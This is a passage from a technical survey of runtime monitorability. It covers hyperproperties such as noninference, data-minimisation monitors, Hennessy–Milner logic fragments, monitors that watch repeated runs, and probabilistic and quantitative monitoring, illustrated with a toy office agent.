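Weak and classical monitorability differ for single runs because a run can reach an ugly prefix, after which no verdict is possible. They coincide for sets of runs. If some finite set B is bad, then whatever the monitor has observed so far, it could next observe the runs in B. The enlarged observation is bad because everything that extends it also extends B. The same argument works for good sets.

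Applying the earlier requirements to every run of the system changes which of them are monitorable. "Every run meets P" is monitorable only if P has a bad prefix or is trivially true.

| P | One run meets P | Every run meets P |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R3, R6 | passes | passes |
| R2: the task is eventually closed | passes | fails |
| R4, R5 | fails | fails |
| "The first event is an approval, and replies recur forever" | fails | passes |

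R2 now fails because its only possible verdict was "satisfied", and no number of successful runs can rule out a later run that never closes its task. The last requirement passes because a run that begins with an approval may be followed by one that begins with something else.

A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every violation shows in at most k finite runs. Observational determinism is 2-safety, and by the argument above, all k-safety hyperproperties are monitorable. According to Finkbeiner and colleagues, Agrawal and Bonakdarpour characterised monitorable formulas by their syntax and gave a monitoring algorithm based on Petri nets. However, a monitor for a k-safety requirement catches a violation only if it observes the offending runs, and a system capable of the two runs above may never produce both while it is being monitored.

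### "For every run there is another"

A monitor cannot reach either verdict on whether a black box satisfies noninference. If an observed run has no matching run without access to the file, one could still come later, and even if every observed run has a match, the next run might not have one.

Stucki and colleagues prove this for formulas of the form ∀π ∃π′ G F, where F is here a condition that compares the two runs at the current step (not the operator "eventually"). Such a formula is non-monitorable exactly when F has two features:

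- Some possible step does not match itself, so a run cannot always serve as its own witness. For noninference, this is any step where the agent reads the file.
- Every possible step has some step that matches it. For noninference, this is the same step without the file access.

Because of the second feature, the set of all possible traces extends any observation and satisfies the formula. We can also build a violating extension by extending all the observed runs to the same length, having the agent read the file at the next step in each, and adding no runs in which it doesn't. Every run then contains a file access, so none can be the required witness. Every observation can therefore be extended to either satisfy or violate the formula.

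If either feature is missing, the formula is monitorable for an uninteresting reason. Without the first, the formula is always true because every run is its own witness, and without the second, a single run can violate it. The theorem covers only formulas of this form, although Stucki and colleagues say it generalises easily to several quantifiers of each kind.

### Fragments and the cost of deciding

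Finkbeiner and colleagues compare three ways a monitor might receive runs. In the *parallel* model, a fixed number of runs arrives at the same time, as when an operator starts several copies of a program with different secrets. In the *bounded sequential* model, runs arrive one after another, up to a known limit. The *unbounded sequential* model, the one considered so far, has no limit.

A limit on the number of runs makes quantifier alternation manageable, because the quantifiers range over a fixed list of runs and an engineer can replace ∀ with "and" and ∃ with "or". If the agent will run exactly twice and has read the file in both runs, noninference is permanently violated. This verdict covers only those two runs, since a third run might have provided a suitable witness.

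For the unbounded model, Finkbeiner and colleagues report that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete for formulas without quantifier alternation. Their proof wrongly assumes that a formula with only ∀ quantifiers is monitorable exactly when the observed runs can always be continued into a violation. Observational determinism does not meet this condition, because two runs that begin with different inputs satisfy its inner formula however they continue. It is still monitorable, since two new runs can violate it. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) correctly state that, for finite runs, a ∀-only formula that is not trivially true is monitorable exactly when it has at least one bad set.

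The correction makes the problem harder. "Every run meets φ" is monitorable exactly when φ is always true or is not a liveness property. Checking whether an LTL formula is a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete, so deciding monitorability in the unbounded model is EXPSPACE-hard, even for formulas with a single ∀. The PSPACE result for the other two models covers all HyperLTL formulas, but it depends on Bauer's 2010 algorithm, whose proof has the gap described earlier.

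### Data minimisation with a model of the program

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* treats a program's specification as that purpose. A program is then minimal if different inputs always give different outputs, because if two different inputs give the same output, the program has collected detail it did not need.

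The paper's example is a program that grants a benefit to anyone with a salary below $10,000. If the monitor observes that 5,000 gives yes and 11,000 gives no, it can't conclude anything yet. If a third run gives yes for 6,500, the monitor reports a violation, because 5,000 and 6,500 led to the same answer. The requirement applies to all pairs of runs, so the monitor needs no knowledge of the program.

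If a tool on the employee's side replaced every salary below 10,000 with 5,000 and every other salary with 15,000, the monitor would never find a violation, because the unchanged program would no longer receive the real salaries. The monitor therefore checks the program together with whatever filters its inputs. If the set of possible inputs is finite, an engineer can also run the program on all of them before deployment and determine whether it meets the requirement.

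The definition is too strict when data comes from several people. Stucki and colleagues use the example of an auction program that outputs the highest bid. Many different combinations of bids give the same output, but no bidder can safely coarsen a bid without knowing the others. *Distributed* minimality therefore requires only that, for any two different values of one input, some choice of the other inputs makes the outputs differ. The auction program meets this requirement because two different bids give different outputs whenever everyone else bids lower.

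Distributed minimality has the form "for all pairs of runs there are two further runs". It is not monitorable for a black box with infinitely many possible inputs, because the runs that show a difference between two input values might always come later. Stucki and colleagues address this with *grey-box* monitoring, which considers only the runs the system can produce, as Henzinger and Saraç do for single runs.

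Suppose a program receives two numbers and returns the first, and a monitor observes (1, 1) → 1 and (1, 2) → 1. The program meets the requirement only if, for some first number, changing the second from 1 to 2 changes the output. A black-box monitor can't rule this out, so it can't report a violation. A monitor with access to the program can determine that the output never depends on the second number and report a violation.

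With exact knowledge of the program, distributed minimality is monitorable if and only if the program violates it or has finitely many possible inputs. Whether the requirement can be monitored thus depends on whether the program satisfies it, which no algorithm can determine for every program. Stucki and colleagues therefore also require that a program can compute the verdicts. They call this "strong monitorability", a third meaning for that phrase.

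Their tool, minion, extracts a logical description of a Java method from its code. For each pair of observed values of an input, it uses a constraint solver to check whether any choice of the other inputs would make the outputs differ. It reports a violation if the solver proves that none would, and gives an inconclusive verdict otherwise. One test method computes a road toll from the hours at which a car passes three stations and the number of passengers. It charges one rate from 9 to 17 and a lower one at other times. After two trips that passed the first station at hours 20 and 2, minion reports a violation, because both hours fall in the lower-rate period and no choice of the other inputs would make the tolls differ.

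In tests on four small Java methods with random inputs, 100 runs at a time, minion found violations in well under a second on average. Analysing the code beforehand took between 2 and 31 seconds. Loops need either an annotation from the programmer or a limit on how many iterations the tool considers, and the limit can make it miss violations.

### How many runs to store and compare

Finkbeiner describes the basic monitor for formulas with k universal quantifiers, which stores every run so far and keeps one automaton state for each combination of k runs. After 1,000 runs, there are a million combinations for k = 2 and a billion for k = 3. For k = 2, the next run adds 2,001 more.

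Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce these numbers by analysing the formula before monitoring starts. If exchanging the two runs makes no difference, the monitor can skip half of the comparisons. If a run always agrees with itself, the monitor can skip comparing a run with itself. If the relation is also transitive, as in "all runs send replies at the same steps", the monitor needs to store only one run and compare every later run with it.

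Observational determinism, which requires runs with the same inputs to produce the same observable outputs, is not transitive. For this and similar requirements, the monitor must store at least one output sequence for each distinct input sequence it has observed. Its memory use therefore grows with the number of distinct input sequences rather than the number of runs.

The monitor can also discard runs that add nothing new. In a conference system where every submitted paper must be visible to the committee one step later, a run with submissions at steps 3 and 4 makes a run with only the submission at step 3 redundant. When many runs start the same way, the monitor can save space by storing their common beginnings once, in a tree. Finkbeiner also describes methods that translate what past runs require of future runs into constraints, instead of storing the runs.

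Chalupa and colleagues reduce the number of runs the monitor has to observe by having an engineer supply a *generator*, a function that constructs further runs from those already observed. For noninference, a generator could rerun a deterministic agent on the same questions with the confidential file removed. The agent has only one run with those questions and no file, so if its replies differ from the observed ones, no witness exists. One observed run is then enough for a final verdict of "violated", and the monitor does not need to store it.

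If the agent behaves randomly, the generator must cover every run that could serve as a witness, or the monitor may report false violations. If the generator constructs runs that the agent cannot produce, the monitor may miss real violations. The constructed runs need to match real runs only in what the formula refers to, which here is the questions, the replies and the absence of the file.

Some requirements refer to runs that the system never produces. *Linearizability* requires that when several processes operate on shared data at once, the results are consistent with some order in which the operations happen one at a time. The formula has the form "for every run there is an ordering", but a monitor can check each observed run without any other runs, because the run has only finitely many orderings and the monitor can construct them all.

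Generators can also help with requirements that have no alternation, because the constructed runs may expose a violation before the system has produced a conflicting pair. Chalupa and colleagues report that this can speed up detection significantly, but in the worst case their algorithm still examines every combination of observed and constructed runs.

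## Requirements about what a system could do

A hyperproperty depends only on which runs a system can produce, but two systems with the same runs can still differ in the choices they offer along the way. Consider two agents that stop after two events. After a request, agent A can either reply or close its task. When agent B receives a request, it enters either a state where it can only reply or one where it can only close the task. Both agents have the same two runs, a request followed by a reply and a request followed by closing the task. "After any request, a reply remains possible" holds for A but not for B, because B may have entered the state where it can only close the task.

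Requirements of this kind are called *branching-time* and concern the choices open to a system in each of its states. The requirements on single runs in earlier sections, such as R1 to R6, are *linear-time*. A branching-time requirement is true or false of a whole system, which theorists model as a graph of states connected by arrows labeled with events.

### Hennessy–Milner logic with recursion

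A formula of Hennessy–Milner logic with recursion is true or false at a state. The formula tt is true at every state and ff at none, "and" and "or" have their usual meaning, and four further operators do the rest:

- [q] φ ("after every request") is true if every arrow for q leads to a state where φ is true. It is also true if there is no such arrow.
- ⟨q⟩ φ ("after some request") is true if at least one arrow for q leads to a state where φ is true.
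- max X. φ, a greatest fixed point, lets φ refer back to the whole formula by the name X, and the repetition may go on forever.
- min X. φ, a least fixed point, does the same, but the repetition must stop after finitely many rounds.

In the table, "any" stands for all seven events of the office agent.

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| ⟨r⟩tt | The agent can reply now |
| [e]ff | The agent cannot leak now |
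| [q]⟨r⟩tt | After any request that comes now, a reply is possible |
| max X.([e]ff ∧ [any]X) | The agent cannot leak now, nor after any sequence of events |
| min X.(⟨s⟩tt ∨ ⟨any⟩X) | The agent can close its task now, or after some finite sequence of events |

If the last row used max instead of min, the formula would also be true of an agent that emits o forever and can never close its task, because such an agent can always put off closing by one more event.

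The logic is a variant of the modal μ-calculus and is more expressive than the branching-time logics CTL and CTL*. Engineers usually check such formulas by model checking, which needs a model of the system.

### One monitor, one run, a verdict on the system

In *Monitorability for the Hennessy-Milner Logic with Recursion*, Francalanza, Aceto and Ingolfsdottir asked which of these formulas a monitor can check without a model. Their monitor is a small process that runs beside the system. For each event the system produces, the monitor follows a matching arrow if it has one and otherwise stops with an inconclusive verdict. Suppose a monitor outputs "satisfied" when a reply directly follows a request, and the run is q o r, with another event o between the request q and the reply r. If the monitor skipped o instead of stopping, it would wrongly report a direct reply.

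The monitor observes one run, but its verdict is about the system. It is sound for a formula if every system on which it can output "violated" violates the formula and every system on which it can output "satisfied" satisfies it. It is violation-complete if every violating system has at least one run on which the monitor can output "violated". This is weaker than violation-completeness for traces, which requires the monitor to detect any violation in the run it observes. If an agent could leak but does not do so in the observed run, the monitor may report nothing.

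No monitor can be complete for both verdicts unless the formula is trivial. For example, the formula ⟨r⟩tt means "the agent can reply now". An agent that does nothing violates it, so a violation-complete monitor would have to output "violated" before any event. It would then reject every agent, including those that can reply.

A sound monitor for these requirements cannot have both verdicts available. If it could output "satisfied" after one sequence of events and "violated" after another, a system capable of both sequences would have to both satisfy and violate the formula. The problem doesn't arise for traces, because a single run follows only one of the two sequences. Francalanza and colleagues therefore call a formula monitorable if some sound monitor is complete for one of the verdicts, which is the partially complete level of the earlier scale.

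### A fragment for each verdict

Two parts of the logic meet this definition. They are called sHML, for violations, and cHML, for satisfactions.

| | sHML | cHML |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | tt, ff, [ ], ∧, max | tt, ff, ⟨ ⟩, ∨, min |
| Example | max X.([q][r]X ∧ [e]ff) | min X.(⟨q⟩⟨r⟩X ∨ ⟨s⟩tt) |
| Read aloud | After any number of answered requests, the agent cannot leak | After some number of answered requests, the agent can close its task |
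| Monitor | On q then r, start again; on e, output "violated" | On q then r, start again; on s, output "satisfied" |

A program builds a monitor for an sHML formula piece by piece. It turns ff into the verdict "violated" and [q] φ into "wait for a request, then run the monitor for φ". An "and" becomes a choice between two monitors, and max becomes a loop to which X jumps back. In the example, the agent's next event decides which branch the monitor takes. If that event is neither q nor e, the monitor stops with no verdict, which is correct because the formula doesn't restrict such runs. The construction for cHML is the mirror image, with tt becoming the verdict "satisfied".

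The program also has to simplify formulas as it translates them. The formula ⟨r⟩tt ∨ ff means the same as ⟨r⟩tt, but a literal translation would let the monitor output "violated" immediately, which is wrong for an agent that can reply.

A monitor built this way may still fail to report something it has observed. The monitor for ⟨q⟩tt ∨ ⟨q⟩⟨r⟩tt can follow a request in two ways, and if it takes the second, it waits for a reply it does not need. Francalanza and colleagues accept this, since their definition requires only that a verdict be possible. An operator would do better to rewrite the formula as ⟨q⟩(tt ∨ ⟨r⟩tt), whose monitor reports every request.

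An sHML formula holds when no run of the system begins in certain ways, and a cHML formula holds when some run does. A single run can therefore show that the system violates an sHML formula or satisfies a cHML formula.

### Why no other formula qualifies

Francalanza and colleagues also prove that the fragments are *maximal*, meaning that every monitorable formula is equivalent to one inside them. The proof translates monitors back into formulas.

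1. Let m be a sound and violation-complete monitor for φ. If no system violates φ, then φ is equivalent to tt, which is in sHML.
2. Otherwise m can output "violated", so by the argument about two verdicts it can never output "satisfied".
3. Translate m into a formula θ. The verdict "violated" becomes ff, and the inconclusive verdict becomes tt. Waiting for q becomes [q], a choice becomes "and", and a loop becomes max. The result is in sHML.
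4. By induction on the structure of m, a system violates θ exactly when m can output "violated" on one of its runs.
5. Because m is sound and violation-complete, those are also exactly the systems that violate φ. So φ and θ are equivalent.

The argument for cHML is symmetric. The proof leaves out monitors that offer a bare verdict as one option in a choice, since it is unclear what such a monitor should do. Aceto and Ingólfsdóttir (1998), in *Testing Hennessy-Milner Logic with Recursion*, earlier proved a related completeness result for tests, which interact with a process instead of only watching it.

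A formula outside both fragments may still be equivalent to a formula in one of them. For example, ⟨e⟩tt ∨ [e]ff ("the agent can leak now, or it cannot") mixes operators from both, but it is always true and therefore equivalent to tt.

Francalanza and colleagues give an example of a formula that has neither a satisfaction-complete nor a violation-complete monitor. For the agent, it is ⟨r⟩tt ∧ ⟨s⟩tt, meaning "the agent can reply now, and it can also close its task now". Consider an agent that has exactly these two options and stops after either. A satisfaction-complete monitor must accept it on some run, say after r. But an agent that can only reply also produces r, so the monitor would wrongly accept it too. A violation-complete monitor must reject an agent that can only close its task, so it outputs "violated" after s or earlier. It would then wrongly reject the agent with both options.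 Once the agent has taken one option, the monitor cannot check whether the other was available.

The formula from the start of this section, [q]⟨r⟩tt, fails for a different reason. An agent that stops right after receiving a request violates it, but the run q looks the same as the beginning of a run in which a reply was possible, and no run can show that a reply was impossible. A monitor also cannot confirm the formula in general, because an agent that never does anything satisfies it, and a monitor that accepted this agent would have to accept every agent.

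### The same formulas read over traces

Formulas outside the fragments can become monitorable if they describe a run instead of a system. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) keeps the syntax of the logic but evaluates it on infinite traces. On a trace, ⟨r⟩φ means that the next event is a reply and φ holds after it, while [r]φ means that if the next event is a reply, φ holds after it. So [q]⟨r⟩tt means "if the first event is a request, the second is a reply", and every run gets a verdict by its second event.

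A verdict on a run may not hold for the system that produced it. For example, the trace q r q r … satisfies [q][q]ff, "the run does not begin with two requests". An agent that can produce this trace still violates the formula in its branching-time reading if it can also begin by receiving two requests in a row.

The gain comes from a trace having exactly one next event. With seven kinds of event, ⟨r⟩φ is equivalent on traces to [r]φ together with [q]ff, [a]ff and the same for each of the other events except r. "Or" can also be monitored, because both halves concern the same run. The monitor reads each event once, passes it to a separate monitor for each half, and outputs "violated" when both of those have done so.

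Aceto and colleagues use this method for all formulas without fixed points, which are the completely monitorable ones on traces. They prove that this limit on complete monitorability holds for any kind of monitor whose verdicts are final and depend on a finite prefix. The generated monitors can reach their verdicts late. For example, ⟨r⟩⟨r⟩ff can never be true, but its monitor may wait for two events before rejecting it. For formulas without fixed points, a set of rewriting rules removes such redundancies, so that the monitor reaches a verdict as soon as the prefix determines it.

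R1 (no payment before an approval) shows how far apart the two readings can be. In this logic it has two natural forms:

- max X.(⟨a⟩tt ∨ ⟨q⟩X ∨ ⟨r⟩X ∨ ⟨e⟩X ∨ ⟨s⟩X ∨ ⟨o⟩X)
- max X.([p]ff ∧ [q]X ∧ [r]X ∧ [e]X ∧ [s]X ∧ [o]X)

On infinite traces the two formulas are equivalent, and a monitor catches every violation. On systems, the first requires only that some possible run of the agent avoids an unapproved payment. No monitor can check this, because an agent that pays at once may have had such a run available and not taken it. The second requires that the agent can never pay before an approval. It is in sHML, so it remains monitorable.

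Aceto and colleagues show that, on infinite traces with finitely many kinds of event, every partially monitorable formula can be rewritten as an equivalent formula in sHML or cHML. Interpreting formulas over traces therefore makes more of them monitorable, but the added formulas express only requirements that the two fragments could already express. The rewritten formula may be much longer.

### Watching the same system several times

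Two runs might show that a system has two options when one run can't. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2025) builds on this by letting a monitor watch a system repeatedly, each time from its initial state. The monitor adds relevant prefixes to a *history* and checks after each addition whether the history proves a violation.

The requirement "the agent cannot both receive an approval and make a payment now" can be written as [a]ff ∨ [p]ff, where a is receiving an approval and p is making a payment. If one run begins with a and another with p, the agent had both options at the start, so it violates the formula. Checking each run separately would never reveal this, because a single trace begins with at most one action and so always satisfies the formula.

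The same evidence is weaker later in a run. Suppose the requirement is [q]([a]ff ∨ [p]ff), which forbids having both options in the same state after a request, and the history contains the runs q a and q p. An agent that can take either option after every request violates the requirement. Another agent might wait for an approval when the invoice is large and pay immediately when it is small. This agent can produce the same two runs, but it satisfies the requirement because it never has both options in the same state.

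The monitor can tell them apart only if the engineer specifies that q is *deterministic*, meaning that a request made in any given state always leads to the same state, or to one that behaves the same way. The engineer has to specify this for each kind of event. In the invoice example, the assumption is false while the log records all requests as q, but it could become true if the log recorded large and small invoices as different events.

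The new fragment is sHML with "or" added, on the condition that every event leading to an "or" in the formula is deterministic. The formula max X.([q][r]X ∧ ([a]ff ∨ [p]ff)) extends the ban on having both options to every state that follows a series of answered requests. It belongs to the fragment if q and r are deterministic. An "or" at the start of a formula needs no such assumption, because all runs begin in the same state.

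A monitor also has to account for internal steps. An agent may check its budget before the request arrives and, depending on the result, be able either only to pay or only to wait for an approval. If the monitor records the result, it won't combine a run in which the agent pays with one in which it waits. Achilleos and colleagues prove that their monitors never report a false violation for formulas in the new fragment. To prove that the monitors can detect every violating system and that the fragment is maximal, they also have to assume that all the internal steps the monitor records are deterministic.

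Violations of formulas with ⟨ ⟩ or min still cannot be detected in general. Extra runs do not help with [q]⟨r⟩tt, for example, because any finite history of an agent that cannot reply after a request could also have come from an agent that can. For satisfactions, extra runs instead make "and" available. Two runs, one beginning with r and one with s, confirm the earlier example ⟨r⟩tt ∧ ⟨s⟩tt.

### How many runs it takes

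The shape of a formula gives a minimum number of runs needed to detect a violation. Achilleos and colleagues assign ff the number 0, and tt and X the number infinity. An "or" adds the numbers of its two sides plus one, an "and" takes the smaller of the two, and [ ] and max change nothing. Detecting a violation takes at least one more run than the resulting number. For [q]([a]ff ∨ [p]ff) the number is 1, so at least two runs are needed. The rule can be wrong unless the two sides of every "or" begin with different events. For example, the single run q r refutes both sides of [q]ff ∨ [q][r]ff.

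There is no corresponding maximum number of runs. For example, max X.([a]ff ∨ ([p]ff ∧ [q][r]X)) requires that if an approval is possible now, a payment is not, and the same holds after the next answered request. If an agent can both approve and pay at the start, the monitor can detect the violation from two runs, a and p. If it can approve but not pay at the start, and can do both after one answered request, the monitor needs three runs: a, q r a and q r p. Each further answered request before the fault appears adds one more run.

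These numbers also apply only if every run is useful. The monitor cannot steer the agent, so the agent may repeat the same behaviour many times before it shows the other option, or never show it.

Achilleos and colleagues apply the method to a model of actor systems, in which concurrent processes communicate by sending each other messages. Messages between known addresses are deterministic, but messages that involve private addresses are not, since two of them may arrive in either order and look identical in the log. In one example, a server can either allocate memory or close the connection after answering a request, although its specification forbids having both options. Two runs are enough for a monitor to detect this fault while the internal messages are visible. If the server makes the addresses of its helper processes private, the monitor can no longer establish that the two runs passed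 through the same state, so it does not report the fault.

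## Probabilistic systems and numerical requirements

The monitors described so far output a conclusive verdict only when it is certain to be correct. If the system's behaviour is random in a regular way, an operator who accepts a small risk of error can sometimes get an answer where certainty is impossible. Other requirements concern a quantity, such as how long replies take, and a monitor can estimate it instead of outputting a verdict.

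### Two kinds of error

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In a *hidden* Markov chain, an observer sees an output from each state but not the state itself, and different states may have the same output.

Suppose an engineer models the system as such a chain. The monitor reads the outputs and may raise an alarm, which is final. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it raises an alarm on a run that meets the requirement. The *missed-detection rate* is the probability that it never raises one on a run that violates the requirement. It is easy to make either rate zero on its own, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and one that always raises an alarm has no missed detections.

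Sistla, Zefran and Feng therefore consider both rates together in *Monitorability of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2011). Under their definition, as restated by Kiefer and Sistla in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015), a system is monitorable for a requirement if, for every bound above zero, some monitor keeps both rates within that bound. Different bounds may require different monitors.

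Under this definition, R4 (every request is eventually answered) can be monitorable. Suppose the agent's mail component is either working or broken from the start, and the log does not record which. Each event is a reply with probability 0.1 if the component works, and no reply ever comes if it is broken. Requests keep arriving in both cases, so with probability 1 an agent with a working component meets R4 and an agent with a broken one violates it. A monitor that raises an alarm when the first 44 events contain no reply detects every broken component. Its false-alarm rate is 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1 per cent, and waiting longer lowers the rate further.

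The monitor has to check a fixed stretch of the run. If it raised an alarm after any 44 consecutive events without a reply, it would eventually raise a false alarm on every working agent, because an infinite run contains such a stretch with probability 1.

Any LTL requirement on a finite Markov chain can be treated in the same way, by combining the chain with a deterministic automaton for the requirement. With probability 1, the combined system eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it then visits every state in the group infinitely often. The group determines whether the run meets the requirement, so the monitor only has to infer from the outputs which group the run will enter.

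### A hidden leak, with numbers

This example adapts one by Kiefer and Sistla. The agent is in one of two states, clean or leaked. It leaks a secret in its first event with probability 0.5 and never leaks afterwards. The log shows o for the first event whether or not the agent leaks. From the second event on, a clean agent emits o with probability 0.6 and r with probability 0.4, while an agent that has leaked emits o with probability 0.4 and r with probability 0.6.

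Both agents can produce every log that starts with o, so no finite log settles whether a leak occurred. However, a monitor can count the events after the first and raise an alarm if most of them are replies. The two error rates are then equal:

| Events counted | False-alarm rate and missed-detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |
| 201 | 0.2% |

The requirement "no leak" is therefore monitorable for this system. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the monitor would need about 10,000 events to reach an error bound of 2 per cent. In general, the number of events needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities, but only with the logarithm of the inverse of the error bound.

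Counting works here because it gives the same answer as a more general method based on the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the log if the agent has leaked, divided by its probability if the agent is clean. Each reply multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each o divides it by 1.5. Kiefer and Sistla describe a monitor that reads a fixed number of events and chooses the more probable explanation. No other monitor reading that many events has a lower sum of the two error rates.

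The second monitor has no fixed length and raises an alarm once the ratio reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 100, this happens when replies outnumber other events by 12, since 1.5¹² is about 130. The monitor detects every leak with probability 1, after 60 counted events on average, and raises an alarm on fewer than 1 per cent of clean runs. On the other clean runs it continues forever without raising an alarm, as a monitor for a safety property does when the property holds.

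Kiefer and Sistla prove that for every monitorable system the error falls exponentially with the number of events, but their general bound is very loose. For the hidden leak, their polynomial-time algorithm computes a constant that guarantees an error of at most 2 per cent only after about 21,000 events, although 101 are enough. They suggest that whether engineers can use such monitors in practice may depend on improving this constant.

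### Deciding whether the errors can vanish

Now suppose that only the second event differs between the two agents, and both emit r and o with equal probability from the third event on. The later events carry no information about the leak, so a monitor that treats both kinds of error equally can never get its error rate below 40 per cent. The requirement is therefore not monitorable, even though the agents behave differently.

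To test whether a requirement is monitorable, Kiefer and Sistla construct two hidden Markov chains from the original one. The first produces outputs with the probabilities they have on violating runs, and the second with those they have on satisfying runs. The requirement is monitorable exactly when a monitor can distinguish the two chains using a single output sequence, with arbitrarily small error.

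They prove that this is possible exactly when the *total variation distance* between the chains is 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two chains assign to the same set of output sequences. In the first leak example, replies make up 60 per cent of the events in the long run if the agent has leaked and 40 per cent if it is clean, each with probability 1. The set of sequences in which the long-run share of replies is 60 per cent therefore has probability 1 in one chain and 0 in the other, so the distance is 1. In the modified example the distance is 0.2. An observer who could restart the agent many times could still tell the two chains apart by counting how often the second event is a reply.

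The distance test takes polynomial time, solving one linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for each state of one of the chains. This result corrects the 2011 paper's claim that monitorability is undecidable for finite-state systems. Sistla and colleagues also defined a stricter notion, strong monitorability, and showed that deciding it is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably harder to check. Their definition adds another meaning to the term.

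Work on *hidden Markov models*, another name for these chains, also uses a definition that applies to individual logs. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) considers finite-automaton monitors and logs up to a fixed length. Each log has a risk, and two thresholds separate the safe logs from the unsafe ones. A correct monitor raises an alarm on every unsafe log and on no safe one. *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, instead gives a probabilistic interpretation to the verdicts that monitors reach on finite traces.

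### When the system's size is unknown

These methods need the exact probabilities of the model. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, assumes much less about the system but lets the monitor observe more of it. The system is a finite Markov chain of unknown size, and the monitor observes each state the chain visits. The monitor also needs a lower bound p on the probability of every possible transition.

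The monitor gives the usual conclusive verdict whenever the prefix is good or bad. Otherwise it works as follows:

1. It records the states and transitions of the run so far, combined with the states of a deterministic automaton for the requirement.
2. It finds the last group of states in this record that can all reach one another.
3. It outputs "satisfied" if a run that stayed in this group forever and visited all of it infinitely often would meet the requirement, and "violated" if not. If the current state is new, it outputs "?".
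4. It also outputs a confidence of (1/(1 − p))ᵐ, where m is the smallest number of times the run has left any state in the group.

Step 3 assumes that the system has only the states and transitions observed in the run. Fischer proves that the chain most likely to produce that run has exactly these states and transitions, and that in this chain the run meets the requirement with probability 0 or 1.

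The confidence measures how strongly the observed run supports the verdict. The verdict can be wrong only if the group has an exit that the run has not yet taken. In that case, some state in the group has such an exit with probability at least p, and the run has left that state at least m times without taking it. The observed run is therefore at least (1/(1 − p))ᵐ times as likely under the best-fitting chain as under any chain in which the verdict might be wrong.

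Suppose the agent moves between "idle" and "working on a request", and p is 0.1. Once it has left each of these states 44 times, the monitor reports that R4 is satisfied with a confidence of about 100. If the agent then enters a new state, "stuck", and stays there for 44 steps, the monitor reports "violated" with a confidence of about 100. If the agent returns to "idle", the verdict changes back to "satisfied" with a confidence of at least 100.

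These verdicts are therefore not final. Fischer guarantees that, with probability 1, the verdict is correct from some point on and the confidence grows without limit, but the output does not show when that point has come. A confidence of 100 does not mean a 99 per cent chance that the verdict is right. Such a probability would require a distribution over the systems the engineer might have, which Fischer considers inappropriate because engineers design systems instead of drawing them at random.

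The paper's one small experiment uses a family of chains in which about 58 per cent of runs meet an "infinitely often" requirement. It compares two ways of estimating this percentage from 100 sampled runs with the same total number of steps. One method gives every run the same number of steps. The other continues each run until the confidence reaches 100, so it may complete fewer runs. When the final group of states in satisfying runs was small, the confidence-based method approached the right value much faster. When this group was large, that method used many steps on each run and became less efficient, while the fixed-length method's performance hardly changed.

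A version of the monitor that forgets old states never needs to store more states than the largest group contains. The method still depends on a correct value of p. Fischer leaves partly visible states and infinite chains to future work.

### Estimating a value

An operator may want to know how long replies take rather than whether every request gets one. In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç (2021) define a *quantitative property* as a function that assigns a value to every infinite trace. A monitor outputs an estimate of this value after each event and may keep revising it forever.

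Two numerical measures of an agent that handles one request at a time are its longest reply delay and its average reply delay. The delay is the number of events from the request to the reply, or the number of events since the request if it is still open.

| Event | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0 | 0 |
| r | 1 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0.5 |
| o | 1 | 1 |
| o | 2 | 1.5 |
| r | 3 | 2 |
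| q | 3 | 1.33 |
| r | 3 | 1.67 |

The longest delay observed so far never decreases, so every output is a lower bound on the true value. The outputs approach that value, or grow without limit if some request never gets a reply. A prefix never determines the value, because a later delay might be longer.

The average can rise and fall, so a single output is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It may also never settle. Suppose the agent alternates between prompt phases, with a delay of 1, and slow phases, with a delay of 3, and each phase handles ten times as many requests as all earlier phases together. The average then swings between about 1.2 and 2.8 forever. Henzinger and Saraç avoid this problem by defining the value as the *limit inferior*, the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, which is about 1.2 here. The monitor's outputs determine this level in the long run,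 but an operator could not tell what it is at any particular moment.

The running average of a yes-or-no output need not converge on an arbitrary trace, but probabilistic assumptions can make it meaningful. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses the ergodic theorem for Markov chains to show that, in its hidden-chain setting, this average converges with probability 1 to a fixed value. The result does not cover an agent whose phases keep growing, because such an agent is not a finite Markov chain.

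Henzinger and Saraç distinguish three levels. At each level, the estimate for a whole run is a limit of the monitor's outputs and must never be on the wrong side of the true value.

- *Universal* monitorability requires the estimate to be exact on every trace.
- *Existential* monitorability requires every prefix to have some continuation on which the estimate is exact.
- *Approximate* monitorability requires only that the estimate never be on the wrong side.

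Every property meets the last condition, because a monitor that always outputs 0 never overestimates a delay. The middle level corresponds to the classical test and has the same weakness. Suppose the agent receives two kinds of request, and the monitor measures delays for only one of them. After any prefix, a request of the measured kind could go unanswered forever, making both the estimate and the true longest delay infinite. The monitor therefore qualifies, even though it ignores the other kind of request. Henzinger and Saraç argue that the main concern should become the precision of the estimate and the resources it requires.

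### Trading memory for precision

A monitor needs two counters to compute the longest delay exactly. The first stores the longest delay so far, and the second counts the current delay. When the current delay reaches the longest so far, the monitor continues counting in the first counter and resets the second. Computing the average delay takes three counters and a division.

A finite-state monitor can't measure the delay exactly, because it has no upper limit. The monitor can count up to some maximum and report that maximum for anything longer. Each additional state lets it count one step further, which makes the estimate more precise.

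With two kinds of request that may be open at the same time, the number of counters determines what the monitor can report:

| Counters | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|
| 4 | the exact longest delay for each kind |
| 3 | the exact longest delay for the first kind, a lower bound for the second |
| 2 | one number that is a lower bound for both |

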